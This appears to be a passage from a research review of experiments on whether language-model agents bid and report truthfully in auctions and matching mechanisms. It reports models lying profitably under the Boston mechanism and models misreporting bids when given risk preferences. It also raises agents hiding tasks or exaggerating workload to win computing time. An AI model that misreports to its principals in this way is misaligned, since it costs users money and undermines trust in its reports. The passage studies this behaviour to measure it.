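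GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini still bid truthfully under the new description. Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from $0.12 to $2.24. In 145 plans, most of them written under the new description, Claude correctly derived the equilibrium for the wrong auction, one in which winners pay their own bids. It had apparently matched the description to a familiar problem. The two GPT-5 models may have reasoned from the rule, or they may have recognised the auction in both wordings.

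Strategic reasoning clearly plays some part in what agents report, since they profited from lying under the Boston mechanism. But it isn't very reliable, since their lies under EADA left them worse off. GPT-5 mini also bid poorly in auctions where bidding an honest estimate is a mistake because of the winner's curse.

A better test would use a strategy-proof rule that appears in no textbook, along with a rule that looks familiar but rewards lying. Zhu and colleagues have also run auctions with a false statement about safety but haven't yet reported the results, which would help show whether models check such statements or just believe them. Until there is such evidence, an operator with an unusual rule can't assume models will be as honest as they are in a standard auction.

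### Do instructions to maximise a user's gain matter?

Telling a model to pursue profit doesn't by itself make it lie when honesty is the most profitable strategy. GPT-5 mini had this instruction in the auctions run by Shah and colleagues, and so did the five models that bid truthfully in Dube's second-price test. But every bidder in those experiments had the same instruction, so the results can't show whether models would have been more or less honest without it.

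The closest evidence comes from instructions about risk. When honesty is a dominant strategy, a bidder's attitude to risk shouldn't affect its bid. But when Zhu and colleagues told the older models they tested to be averse to risk, the average shortfall in bids grew from $2.67 to $4.71. When told to seek risk, Claude 3.5 Haiku bid $8.40 too much on average. A user's harmless-sounding preference, such as "be cautious", could therefore make a proxy misreport and cost the user money.

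Another prompt told bidders that everyone was rational and trying to maximise their earnings, and asked which strategy all rational bidders would settle on. It reduced the average error from $3.16 to $2.13. Because the prompt also implied that a single best strategy existed, the mention of earnings may have had nothing to do with the improvement.

### Reports about tasks and abilities

In all three sets of experiments, the prompt gave each model its type as a single value or a short ranking, and the model only had to pass it on. An agent in a real task market may have to report which jobs it already has, how busy it is, how urgent its work is or how likely it is to succeed, and it may have to estimate some of these first. None of the three studies tests such reports or a VCG auction for combinations of tasks, so they don't show whether a model would hide a task, as the couriers did, or exaggerate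 its workload to get more computing time.

The forecasting experiments by Kaddour and colleagues and by Fradkin and Krishnan asked models about their abilities, but the models had nothing to gain by exaggerating, so the results measure self-knowledge rather than honesty. A study of honesty would have to compare what a model reports when claiming high ability wins it work with what it reports when nothing is at stake.

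The models tested are also dated. Most of the detailed evidence on wording and clock auctions comes from models released between mid-2024 and early 2025. The matching experiment used GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, without extended reasoning. By December 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released much stronger models. The near-perfect bids of GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini suggest that these newer models would do well in a standard second-price auction, but they may also be better at finding profitable lies where a protocol allows them. Claude Sonnet 5's mistake shows that a model can be exactly truthful under one description of a rule and far off under another.
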